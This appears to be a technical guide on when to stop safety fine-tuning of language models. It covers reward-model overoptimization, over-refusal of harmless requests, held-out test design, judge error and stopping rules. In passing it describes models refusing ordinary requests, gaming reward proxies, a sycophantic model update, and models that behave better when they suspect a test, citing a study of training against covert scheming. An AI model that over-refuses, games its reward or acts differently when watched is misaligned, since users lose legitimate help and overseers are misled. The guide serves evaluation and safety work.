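# When to stop safety fine-tuning: choosing a checkpoint before further training does harm

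## What safety fine-tuning is and how too much of it does harm

Safety fine-tuning is further training that aims to make an already trained AI model behave more safely. A developer first trains a large language model on a vast body of writing until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Little in that stage teaches the model to treat a request for bomb-making instructions differently from a request for a soup recipe. The developer then fine-tunes the same network on far fewer examples to make it refuse dangerous requests, resist trickery and, more generally, give answers that people prefer.

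Training runs in small steps, each of which slightly changes the network's internal numbers. More steps usually help at first, but later ones can do harm, often while the score that training is meant to raise still looks good. In practice, deciding when to stop means choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments of the run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and had between 10 and 31 to choose from per run. On their tasks, mostly mathematics, the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

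### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages, and much current practice is based on this method. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the model learned to imitate them. SFT raises the probability that the model gives to each word of a written answer. If the written answers to harmful prompts are refusals, SFT teaches the model to refuse.

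Next they built a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give each answer a score r. For any pair of answers, training drives down the quantity

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the better answer leads by 2 points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13.

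The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Unless it is constrained, reinforcement learning can move a model far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one of them a refusal, and training raises the probability of refusal from 30% to 90%. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It is zero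 when the two models are identical. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the model has improved, since a model can get better after a large change or worse after a small one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on pairs of better and worse answers and, as *InstructionCP* (2024) notes, does not need a learned reward function. It uses the formula above but replaces r with a multiple of the log-ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Training directly widens the gap in this quantity between the better and the worse answer.

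In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, such as "jailbreak" prompts that get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and train it to handle those inputs properly. They then repeat the search on the updated model. Outsiders also search for such inputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

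### Classical early stopping

All of these methods fit a model to a finite set of examples, and the standard precaution is to hold some examples back. Developers train the model on the training set, compare checkpoints on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen checkpoint performs. The validation and test sets have to be separate. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (Bengio, 2012) explains that data used to make a choice can no longer give an unbiased estimate of performance. The chosen checkpoint scored best partly by luck on those particular examples. Related examples also need to go in the same set. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so that nobody with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test sets.

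Early stopping uses the validation set to decide when to end training. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, examined the method systematically on small neural networks. The textbook version checks the validation error every few epochs (passes through the training data), stops as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from that previous check. Real error curves are too bumpy for this rule. One of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The best stopping point was epoch 205, but the textbook rule would have stopped training the first time the error rose.

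Prechelt compared stopping rules that tolerate some rises in validation error. One group stops training when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage, and another stops after the error rises a set number of times in a row. The rest compare the rise in validation error with how fast the training error is still falling. Under every rule, the weights kept are those with the lowest validation error, not the final ones. Over 1,296 runs, slower rules cut the test error by about 4% and took about four times as long. In *Early Stopping*, a practical guide based on the same kind of runs, Prechelt recommends fast rules unless a gain of that size is worth the wait. For safety fine-tuning it often will be, because the run is short compared with the training before it.

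Practitioners now call this tolerance patience. Under the rule in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, training stops when the validation error has not fallen by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) gives an example in which a run with a patience of 20 epochs stops at epoch 70 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, the run continues to epoch 140 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 100, which has a lower validation loss. Bengio describes a variant in which patience increases each time the run reaches a new best validation result.

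Early stopping software does not always return the best checkpoint. Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, has an early stopping tool with a setting called "restore_best_weights". According to its documentation, when this setting is off, the user gets the weights from the last training step, after the readings that showed no improvement.

Early stopping helps most when the labels are noisy. Networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones later, so a run that stops before fitting the mislabelled ones has learned mostly from the correct ones. Dive into Deep Learning reports little benefit when the labels are clean and the categories are clearly separable. Human preference data is noisy. The contractors who labelled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

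### Four ways that further training does harm

In safety fine-tuning, a single metric measured on held-out examples often doesn't reflect what the developer wants. Classical early stopping relies on such a metric, so training can continue past the best checkpoint while the metric is still improving.

| Failure | What rises as training continues | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Score on the training examples | The same score on new examples |
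| Overoptimization | Score from the reward model, on new prompts too | The quality that the score stood for |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmful prompts that the model refuses | Share of harmless prompts that it answers |
| Side effects | Score on the trained behaviour | Scores on behaviour that nobody was training |

The classical method detects overfitting, in which the model memorizes particulars of its training examples and gets worse on new ones by the same measure. Adversarial training can cause a form of this called robust overfitting, in which resistance to attacks on new inputs falls while resistance on the training inputs still rises.

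Overoptimization looks much the same on a chart but has a different cause. A reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want. As reinforcement learning continues, the language model gets better at earning a high score, but the quality of its answers peaks and then declines. *Over Optimization*, Lambert's textbook chapter on RLHF, gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare word fragments that the model repeats because of a quirk in the reward model. Lambert connects this pattern to Goodhart's law, best known in the later paraphrase "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

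This distinction matters when choosing a checkpoint because the usual check for overfitting does not detect overoptimization. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*, a lecture version of the chapter, that the score will still climb on fresh prompts if the same reward model scores them. The decline will show only on a different measure that is closer to the real goal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it. The training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics, but OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Sometimes developers deliberately train on a proxy that differs from the goal. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

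Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can occur without memorization or a flawed proxy. The model may refuse more harmful prompts, including new ones, but also refuse more harmless ones. Two rates describe this trade-off. The harmful-prompt refusal rate (H) is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses, and the benign refusal rate (B) is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything has an H and a B of 100%, so H alone is not enough to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

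Small changes in B can matter more than they seem to, since most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. A later checkpoint that raises H from 90% to 95% refuses five more of them. If it also raises B from 2% to 5%, it refuses 297 more harmless requests. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much damage the five harmful requests could do.

In the best-known case, from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for ending a program, and warned against harming processes "or any other living being". Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF itself for such answers. The balance between caution and usefulness depends on the developers' guidelines for the training data, and also on the instructions and filters around a deployed model. If the training data is badly balanced, choosing an earlier checkpoint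 may therefore not fix the problem.

Side effects are changes in behaviour that the training wasn't meant to cause. Ouyang and colleagues saw performance on public language benchmarks drop during reinforcement learning, and mixed some of the original text-prediction training back in to restore it. Preference training can also improve a model's chat performance while making it worse at mathematics and coding. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose to release a checkpoint that scored higher in mathematics, code and reasoning rather than one of those that did best on chat tests.

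Fine-tuning can also damage safety itself. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trains models on insecure code and keeps the latest checkpoint that shows no significant difference from models trained on secure code. A stopping rule can respond to this damage only if someone measures it.

### Stopping too soon

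Stopping too early can also do harm. A model with too little safety training may still comply with harmful requests, and its refusals may be crude. Partway through a run, it may have learned that the word "kill" tends to precede a refusal, but not how killing a process differs from killing a person. More training on examples that draw this distinction should then lower B. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) treats training as something that can be either too short or too long. Its search covers 108 combinations of learning rate, number of epochs and batch size, and scores each resulting checkpoint on both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

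A stopping rule based on the wrong metric can also end a run too soon. When Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT, validation loss began to worsen after one epoch. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because the extra training improved both reward model scores and human ratings. A patience rule based on validation loss would have stopped the run before those improvements.

Chang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Across 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint. Rules that scored the model's generated answers did better than validation loss, but showed no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. The tasks were mathematics and common-sense questions, so the figures do not carry over to refusals or attacks. They do mean that an earlier checkpoint should not be assumed to be better than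 the last one without evidence.

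## Building held-out tests that can show harm

Evidence for or against an earlier checkpoint has to come from held-out tests, which measure the model on prompts, attacks or judgements that training never used. A test can be held out in one respect but not in others. For instance, it may put new harmful requests inside a jailbreak that the model has trained on, or score responses with the same reward model that training optimizes against. Developers have to decide what to hold out before the run starts, because a prompt is no longer held out once the model has trained on it.

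### What to hold out

The easiest test uses new prompts of the same kind as the training data, and it reveals memorization. Related prompts, including rewrites of the same request, must all go in either the training set or the test set. Such rewrites are common in safety datasets. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took at most 200 from any one user. This kind of test misses faults that carry over to new prompts. If a model refuses everything that contains the word "kill", its harmful-prompt refusal rate (H) will be just as high on new prompts as on old ones.

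Public test sets become less informative with age. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents. Google's Gemini 3 scored 93.1% on a group of older public safety tests but responded safely to only 55.5% of the new prompts. Part of the gap arises because the method used to build the new set favours difficult prompts. The older score also combines seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. This combined score had almost no rank correlation with the new results (−0.02), while the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67. Developers comparing checkpoints should report different measurements separately, and should generate new prompts once and give every checkpoint the same ones.

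Testing with new attack types shows whether the model has learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the ones in its training data. Good results on plainly worded requests can't replace these tests. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, until it responded safely to every request in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They then attacked it using 200 AdvBench prompts. AutoDAN, which keeps changing a prompt in search of a version that works, succeeded 84.5% of the time. Another attack, which writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, succeeded 27.5% of the time.

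Results on a single new attack don't show how a model will respond to others. Deniz and colleagues tried to extract personal information from confidential documents in six ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 never leaked any when the request looked like a database query, but it did in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase a record. An average over the six would hide this difference. No test of this kind covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

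Testing on new topics can reveal over-refusal limited to one field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was given 12 harmless biology research prompts five times each and refused 91.7% of the time. This would barely change its score on a general test with few biology prompts. Over-refusal also varies by model. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 laboratory requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%.

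Testing a model in new languages shows whether its refusals, and its ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, carry over from the language of training. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English, so a test set taken from it would show almost nothing about other languages. Translation can remove the wording that made a prompt harmful or harmless, so someone who speaks the language should check the translated prompts. Tests can't cover every topic and language, so it makes sense to start with those the model's users need most.

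### Splitting the preference data

A new judge or reward model can reveal overoptimization, which new prompts alone can't. To get one, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the language model against one reward model and used the other only to score its answers.

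The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher scores. Such a gap is a warning because it shows that part of the recent gain appears only in the training reward model's scores. It doesn't show that training has started to do harm, since the held-out score may still be rising. The checkpoint to examine is the one where the held-out score levels off or starts to fall.

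Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, because only differences between scores from the same model are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score would leave a reward model's predictions unchanged. Bai and colleagues therefore calculated each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples and subtracted that average from its other scores. The split also leaves each reward model with less data. According to a formula they fitted to reward models trained on helpfulness data, halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

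Bai and colleagues caution that the experiments are not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. Broken web links are a likely example. The crowdworkers who supplied their preference data did little fact-checking and often chose answers containing links that didn't work. Both halves of the data would include that preference, so a language model that learned to invent links could score well with both reward models.

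Splitting the data by labeller helps a little. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of their training labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that individual labellers' quirks had little effect, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that most labellers make.

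A more reliable check is to have people compare answers from several checkpoints. When Bai and colleagues did this, people's choices showed much smaller gains than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single answers at the end of conversations that other models had produced, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the checkpoints being tested. Held-out prompts should therefore match real use in format as well as subject.

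### When validation loss is the wrong signal

InstructGPT is the best-known case in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was the wrong one to choose. Ouyang and colleagues kept training well after validation loss began to rise, then chose the final SFT model by its reward model score on the validation set. They had found that this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

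The two measures can disagree because validation loss depends on the exact words of the reference answer. Suppose the reference refusal begins with "Sorry". An early checkpoint gives that word a probability of 40%, and a later one gives it 10% because it is now more likely to begin with "I can't". The loss on that word rises from 0.92 to 2.30, although both checkpoints refuse. Validation loss can keep rising as a model assigns more probability to good wording of its own. When validation loss rises during SFT, developers should score some complete answers before they stop the run.

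The reward model could serve as a held-out judge at this stage because SFT did not train against it. The next stage, reinforcement learning, used the reward model's score as its training target, so the score was no longer a held-out test. Developers who run several stages therefore need to check at each one whether a test is still held out.

### Test sets for over-refusal

Random samples of ordinary requests contain few that a model is likely to refuse by mistake. Researchers have therefore built test sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

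For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types. All are short English questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Other types cover violence in video games, definitions of dangerous things and historical events. They also made small edits to turn the harmless prompts into 200 harmful counterparts, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. These show whether a model does well on the harmless prompts only because it answers everything. They point out that good results prove little, even though a bad result demonstrates a specific weakness.

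*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five milder ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. Newer models answered most of the 80,000, so the benchmark also includes OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time refused.

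Some of those refusals may have been correct. In a comparison with expert labels, the voting models labelled 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to 1.8% of the prompts in the full set could be harmful. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so mislabelled ones probably make up a larger share of the hard subset than of the full set. Developers should read a sample of the refused prompts before treating every refusal as a mistake.

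To build FalseReject, Zhang and colleagues had one model write harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while another judged whether they were actually dangerous. They kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The dataset has about 15,000 training prompts with answers and 1,100 test prompts that people also checked.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave all three sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a response as a refusal only when two judge models agreed.

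| Test set | Harmless prompts | Who wrote them | Share refused by the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | 0.4–2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | About 1,000 | A language model | 6.2–32.8% |
| FalseReject (test prompts) | About 1,100 | Language models, with human checks | 15.2–45.2% |

On XSTest, the six models refused only about one to seven prompts each, which is too few to tell them apart. The set is still useful for smaller models and for runs in progress. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small open models refused between 2.0% and 45.6% of the harmless prompts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the harmful ones straight after SFT on a fixed refusal, so both rates had room to rise or fall.

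All three sets are public, so their prompts can easily end up in training data. Even training on similar prompts can inflate a score. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with and without FalseReject's training prompts in the mix. Adding those prompts raised the share of FalseReject test prompts that the model answered at least in part from 57.4% to 98.8%, but raised the same share on OR-Bench-Hard-1K only from 44.6% to 64.7%. The model still refused more than a third of the OR-Bench-Hard-1K prompts, which testing on FalseReject alone would have missed.

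OR-Bench is not fully independent of training on FalseReject, because Zhang and colleagues drew the people, places and ideas in FalseReject's prompts from existing datasets, including XSTest and OR-Bench. A developer who trains on FalseReject should therefore find or write another test for over-refusal.

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs of memorization in the model itself. *Measurement Artifacts* applied two such checks to AdvBench. One, Min-K% Prob, tests whether the model assigns relatively high probability to even the least predictable words in a passage. Neither check found evidence that memorized prompts were causing the refusals. Developers can search their training data directly for test prompts and close paraphrases, which is simpler and more reliable.

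### Judge error and human audits

A refusal rate depends on who or what labels the answers. The simplest method is string matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues found that it counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster. Jordan found errors in both directions. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by string matching but 20.9% by the judge models, because it often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally, and its rate was 7.0% by string matching but 11.5% by the judge models.

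Judge models, which are language models that label another model's answers, handle varied wording better but make their own mistakes. Röttger and colleagues labelled answers by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4's. For Llama 2 without its system prompt, the full refusal rate on harmful prompts was 97.5% by the human labels and 72.5% by GPT-4's. Both methods ranked the models in the same broad order, which may be enough for comparing products, but a stopping rule that sets a limit on H or on the benign refusal rate (B) needs accurate rates.

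Some judge models don't measure the behavior being tested. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that it would correctly label the refusal of a harmless prompt as safe, missing the over-refusal. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a judge model classed answers that directed users to support services as engagement with a harmful request, so Anthropic's models appeared to refuse less than they did.

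If a judge made the same errors at every checkpoint, comparisons between checkpoints would still be informative. But fine-tuning changes how a model refuses, and that can change the error rate. Let s be the share of real refusals that the judge recognizes, and f the share of real answers that it mistakes for refusals. Then

measured B = s × B + f × (1 − B).

Suppose the judge detects 95% of refusals (s) and wrongly counts 2% of other responses as refusals (f). If an early checkpoint has a true over-refusal rate (B) of 3%, the measured rate is 4.8%. At a later checkpoint, the true rate has risen to 4%, but the refusals have become longer and politer, and the judge now detects only 70% of them. The measured rate is 4.7%, so over-refusal appears to have fallen slightly even though it has risen by a third.

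Having people label a sample of the answers gives estimates of s and f, which can be used to correct the measured rate: B = (measured B − f) / (s − f). The sample should include answers from early and late checkpoints, and the readers should not know which checkpoint wrote which answer. It should also include plenty of answers that the judge labelled as refusals, because a random sample will contain few of them when B is low. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge model with the majority view of nine people on 500 answers and found 92.5% agreement. Labelling took an average of 73 seconds per answer, so one reader could label 500 in about ten hours. Jordan labelled 100 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. Where the two judge models agreed with each other, his label matched theirs 91.0% of the time.

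Developers also need to keep the rest of the test setup, such as the system prompt and any filters, the same for every checkpoint. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, cut its full refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 38% to 14%. Jordan recorded the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the providers' filters. Fine-tuning the model does not change these filters, so counting their blocks as refusals would make checkpoints harder to compare.

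### Models that recognize tests

All these tests rely on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. Some models now write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and they may behave better as a result. If bad behaviour becomes rarer as safety fine-tuning continues, the model may have improved, or it may have become better at spotting tests. Testing with new prompts doesn't show which, because the model may recognize those as tests too.

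OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, encountered this problem in a 2025 study of training models not to scheme (secretly pursue their own aims). The training made covert misbehaviour much rarer, but it also made the models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced the misbehaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

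Suppose an early checkpoint misbehaves in 20% of trials and never mentions a test. A later one misbehaves in only 10%, but it mentions a test in half of its trials and behaves well in all of those. In the other half, it still misbehaves 20% of the time. The lower overall rate therefore gives little reason to expect better behaviour in real use, where the model may not suspect a test.

Developers can record how often each checkpoint's outputs mention being tested, and compare its behaviour with and without those mentions. This will miss cases where the model detects a test but its output doesn't mention it. Prompts modelled on real use are harder to recognize as tests than standard test questions are, and monitoring after release can show whether behaviour has changed outside the tests.

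### A minimum set of tests for one run

Before the run starts, the developer should have the following ready:

- **Harmful prompts, to measure H.** Keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split, and include plainly worded requests as well as attacks.
- **Harmless prompts, to measure B.** Use a set that the model doesn't already pass almost perfectly, and add ordinary requests from the product's main topics and languages.
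- **At least one attack type that training doesn't use.** Report its success rate separately from those of familiar attacks.
- **A judge that training doesn't use.** For RLHF, this means a second reward model trained on separate preference data, and human comparisons of a few checkpoints.
- **A human audit of the labels.** Cover early and late checkpoints, and hide from the readers which is which.
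- **A few tests of skills that the run isn't meant to change.** These catch side effects.
- **A count of how often the model mentions tests.** Look for a rise that coincides with an improvement in behaviour.
- **A final set that nobody opens until the choice is made.** It should contain new harmful and harmless prompts and, if possible, another unused attack. Score the chosen checkpoint on it once. If the checkpoint fails, the next candidate will need a new final set.

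## Setting limits and a stopping rule before the run

Once the tests are ready, the developer has to decide which results will be good enough. This should happen before the run starts, because someone who has already seen the scores can usually find a reason why a favourite checkpoint should pass. The plan has six steps:

1. Set a floor on H, the lowest value that is acceptable.
2. Among the checkpoints that meet the floor, choose the one with the lowest B.
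3. Set limits on general ability, and exclude any checkpoint that breaks one.
4. Fix how often to test, and how many bad results in a row will end the run.
5. Score the chosen checkpoint once on a fresh set of prompts.
6. Repeat the run with new seeds.

### A floor on H, then the lowest B

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) followed the first two steps, with a floor of 90%, to choose among fine-tuned versions of five models. The figures below are invented and add a limit on general ability. The mathematics score may fall at most 2 points below the starting model's 71.

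| Checkpoint | H | B | Mathematics score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 84% | 4% | 71 | Below the floor |
| Step 200 | 91% | 7% | 70 | Chosen |
| Step 300 | 94% | 6% | 66 | Breaks the mathematics limit |
| Step 400 | 95% | 11% | 69 | Meets both limits, but B is higher than at step 200 |

A higher floor can leave only candidates with a worse B, or no candidates at all. When Zbib and colleagues raised theirs from 90% to 95%, the lowest available B rose by between 7.8 and 23.4 percentage points for four of the models, and the fifth had no candidate left. The plan should therefore specify in advance what will happen if nothing qualifies. It may also need separate floors for different dangers, since a model can reach 90% overall by refusing every request for an insult but few requests about weapons.

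A checkpoint that barely meets the floor on a test may actually be below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, studied the same kind of rule for classifiers, which keeps one type of error under a limit and makes the other as rare as possible. In 1,000 simulated datasets, they chose the cut-off that just kept the first type of error at or below 5% in the sample, but the true error was within the limit only about half the time. They propose a stricter cut-off that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit below a chosen level.

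The same reasoning gives a margin for H. If a checkpoint's true H is 90%, a test with 500 harmful prompts has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. To keep the chance of wrongly passing it to 5%, the developer should require a measured H of about 92.2%. With 100 prompts, the requirement rises to about 95%.

Errors by the judge model widen the margin. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a failure rate is under a limit when a judge supplies most of the labels. The method estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, as in the correction for judge error described earlier. It then calculates the failure rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty.

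If the refusal floor is 90%, the limit on non-refusals is 10%. A judge that catches 90% of non-refusals and wrongly flags 5% of refusals would then flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5%, of answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 1,000 test answers, and human labels for 100 non-refusals and 100 refusals, the formula sets the passing mark at 9.8%. Labelling 400 refusals instead of 100 would relax it to 11.0%, while adding any number of test prompts would relax it to no more than 10.2%. A developer whose good checkpoints keep failing may therefore need more human labels rather than a bigger test. Feng and colleagues found that if the judge is poor enough, it is better to drop it and rely on the human labels alone.

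### What the floor implies about costs

A floor of 90% is a round number. To see whether it makes sense for a particular product, the developer can estimate the average cost of errors per request:

expected cost = (1 − p) × B × W + p × (1 − H) × M,

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, W is the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless request, and M is the cost of failing to refuse a harmful one.

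In one of the runs by Zbib and colleagues, fine-tuning raised B from 8.3% to 18.6% and H from 69.9% to 92.4%. If 1% of requests are harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the fine-tuned model wrongly refuses about 1,020 more of the 9,900 harmless ones and correctly refuses 22.5 more of the 100 harmful ones. That is about 45 extra wrongful refusals for each extra correct one, so the change is worthwhile only if failing to refuse a harmful request is more than 45 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

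This ratio depends heavily on p, the share of requests that are harmful. It is about 4 when p is 10% and about 457 when p is 0.1%. The same checkpoint could therefore suit a product that attracts abuse but not a homework helper. The estimate of p has to come from real use, because test sets contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than most products receive.

The formula also counts every non-refusal as a failure, which overstates the harm. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 answers to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse, and only 25 were harmful or helped with the request. Nine mixed refusal with some compliance, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. If only 25 in every 44 extra refusals prevent a harmful answer, and the rest prevent no harm, a harmful answer has to be about 80 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify the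 change.

For requests where a single failure could be catastrophic, M is enormous and very uncertain, so an average cost is a poor guide and a strict floor is easier to defend. For milder requests, the formula can show that a floor would cause hundreds of wrongful refusals for each harmful request it stops.

### Limits on general ability

A limit on general ability might be a fall of no more than 2 points in the mathematics score. It should not be "no significant fall", because a real fall will rarely be statistically significant on a small test.

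In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested each model twice without changing it to measure chance variation. On one group of 180 questions, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. He also calculated the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With 35 harmful requests, this change was between 11 and 23 points, and halving it would take four times as many questions.

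Kaplan uses a 90% confidence interval to report how large a change could have gone unnoticed. A developer can apply the same idea to a limit by requiring the whole interval to lie inside it. If a checkpoint scores 0.5 points below the starting model, with a standard error of 1.2, the interval runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 1.5. The checkpoint has not yet met a limit of 2 points, so the developer needs to test it on more questions.

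Developers should retest the starting model alongside the checkpoints, since Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Setting only a few limits also helps avoid false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a checkpoint that has lost no ability, that checkpoint will fail at least one test 65% of the time.

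### How often to test and when to stop

Frequent tests catch a decline sooner, but they take more computing time and make it more likely that noise will end a good run. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a service that fine-tunes models for many customers in *EvalStop*. Their rule ends a run after its held-out score falls in two successive tests, and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main experiment, 80% of the runs were RLHF. About 60% of those were overoptimizing, while quality kept rising in the other RLHF runs.

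| Stopping rule | Precision: share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing | Recall: share of overoptimizing runs stopped | False alarms: share of healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed time (50% or 65% of the way through) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed-time rule stops every RLHF run, healthy or not. Its false-alarm rate is below 100% only because the healthy runs include other kinds of fine-tuning that the rule doesn't apply to. The loss rule does badly because training loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and overoptimizing runs.

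Zhang, Sun and colleagues generated these curves from formulas, not from real training runs. The formulas made every overoptimizing run peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then lose 0.10 to 0.30 of its score, while every healthy run improved until the end, apart from noise. A rule that looks for a fall after a peak will naturally do well on such curves. According to the paper, the main missing check is a trial on real training records.

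Many real runs level off instead, and the rule would often stop those by chance. When three scores differ only by independent noise, they come in descending order one time in six, however small the noise is. On a completely flat run, two successive declines occur about half the time within six tests and 97% of the time within 20. Stopping then does little harm if the run would have stayed flat, but it can cut off a later improvement. A safer rule also requires the score to have fallen from its best value by more than noise can easily explain.

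Even with the simulated curves, noisier tests made the rule less reliable. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, it missed 11% of overoptimizing runs and stopped 7% of healthy ones, and at 0.12 it missed 30% and stopped 14%. For comparison, a refusal rate of 10% measured on 35 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. The simulated declines were also large, and detecting a rise in B of only 2 or 3 percentage points would take a much more precise test.

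The test interval and the patience have to suit each other. With a test after every 15% of the run, only two or three tests remain after a typical simulated peak. A patience of two stopped 93 runs on average, a patience of three stopped 57, and a patience of four stopped 2. With a patience of two, testing after every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, testing after every 15% saved 9.9%, and testing after every 30% saved 0.7%.

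EvalStop tracks one score that should rise, whereas refusal training has two rates, H and B, that tend to rise together. The developer can apply a patience rule to the expected cost, or to B once H has passed its floor. If the whole run takes little compute, it may be simpler to finish it, save every checkpoint and choose among them afterwards.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

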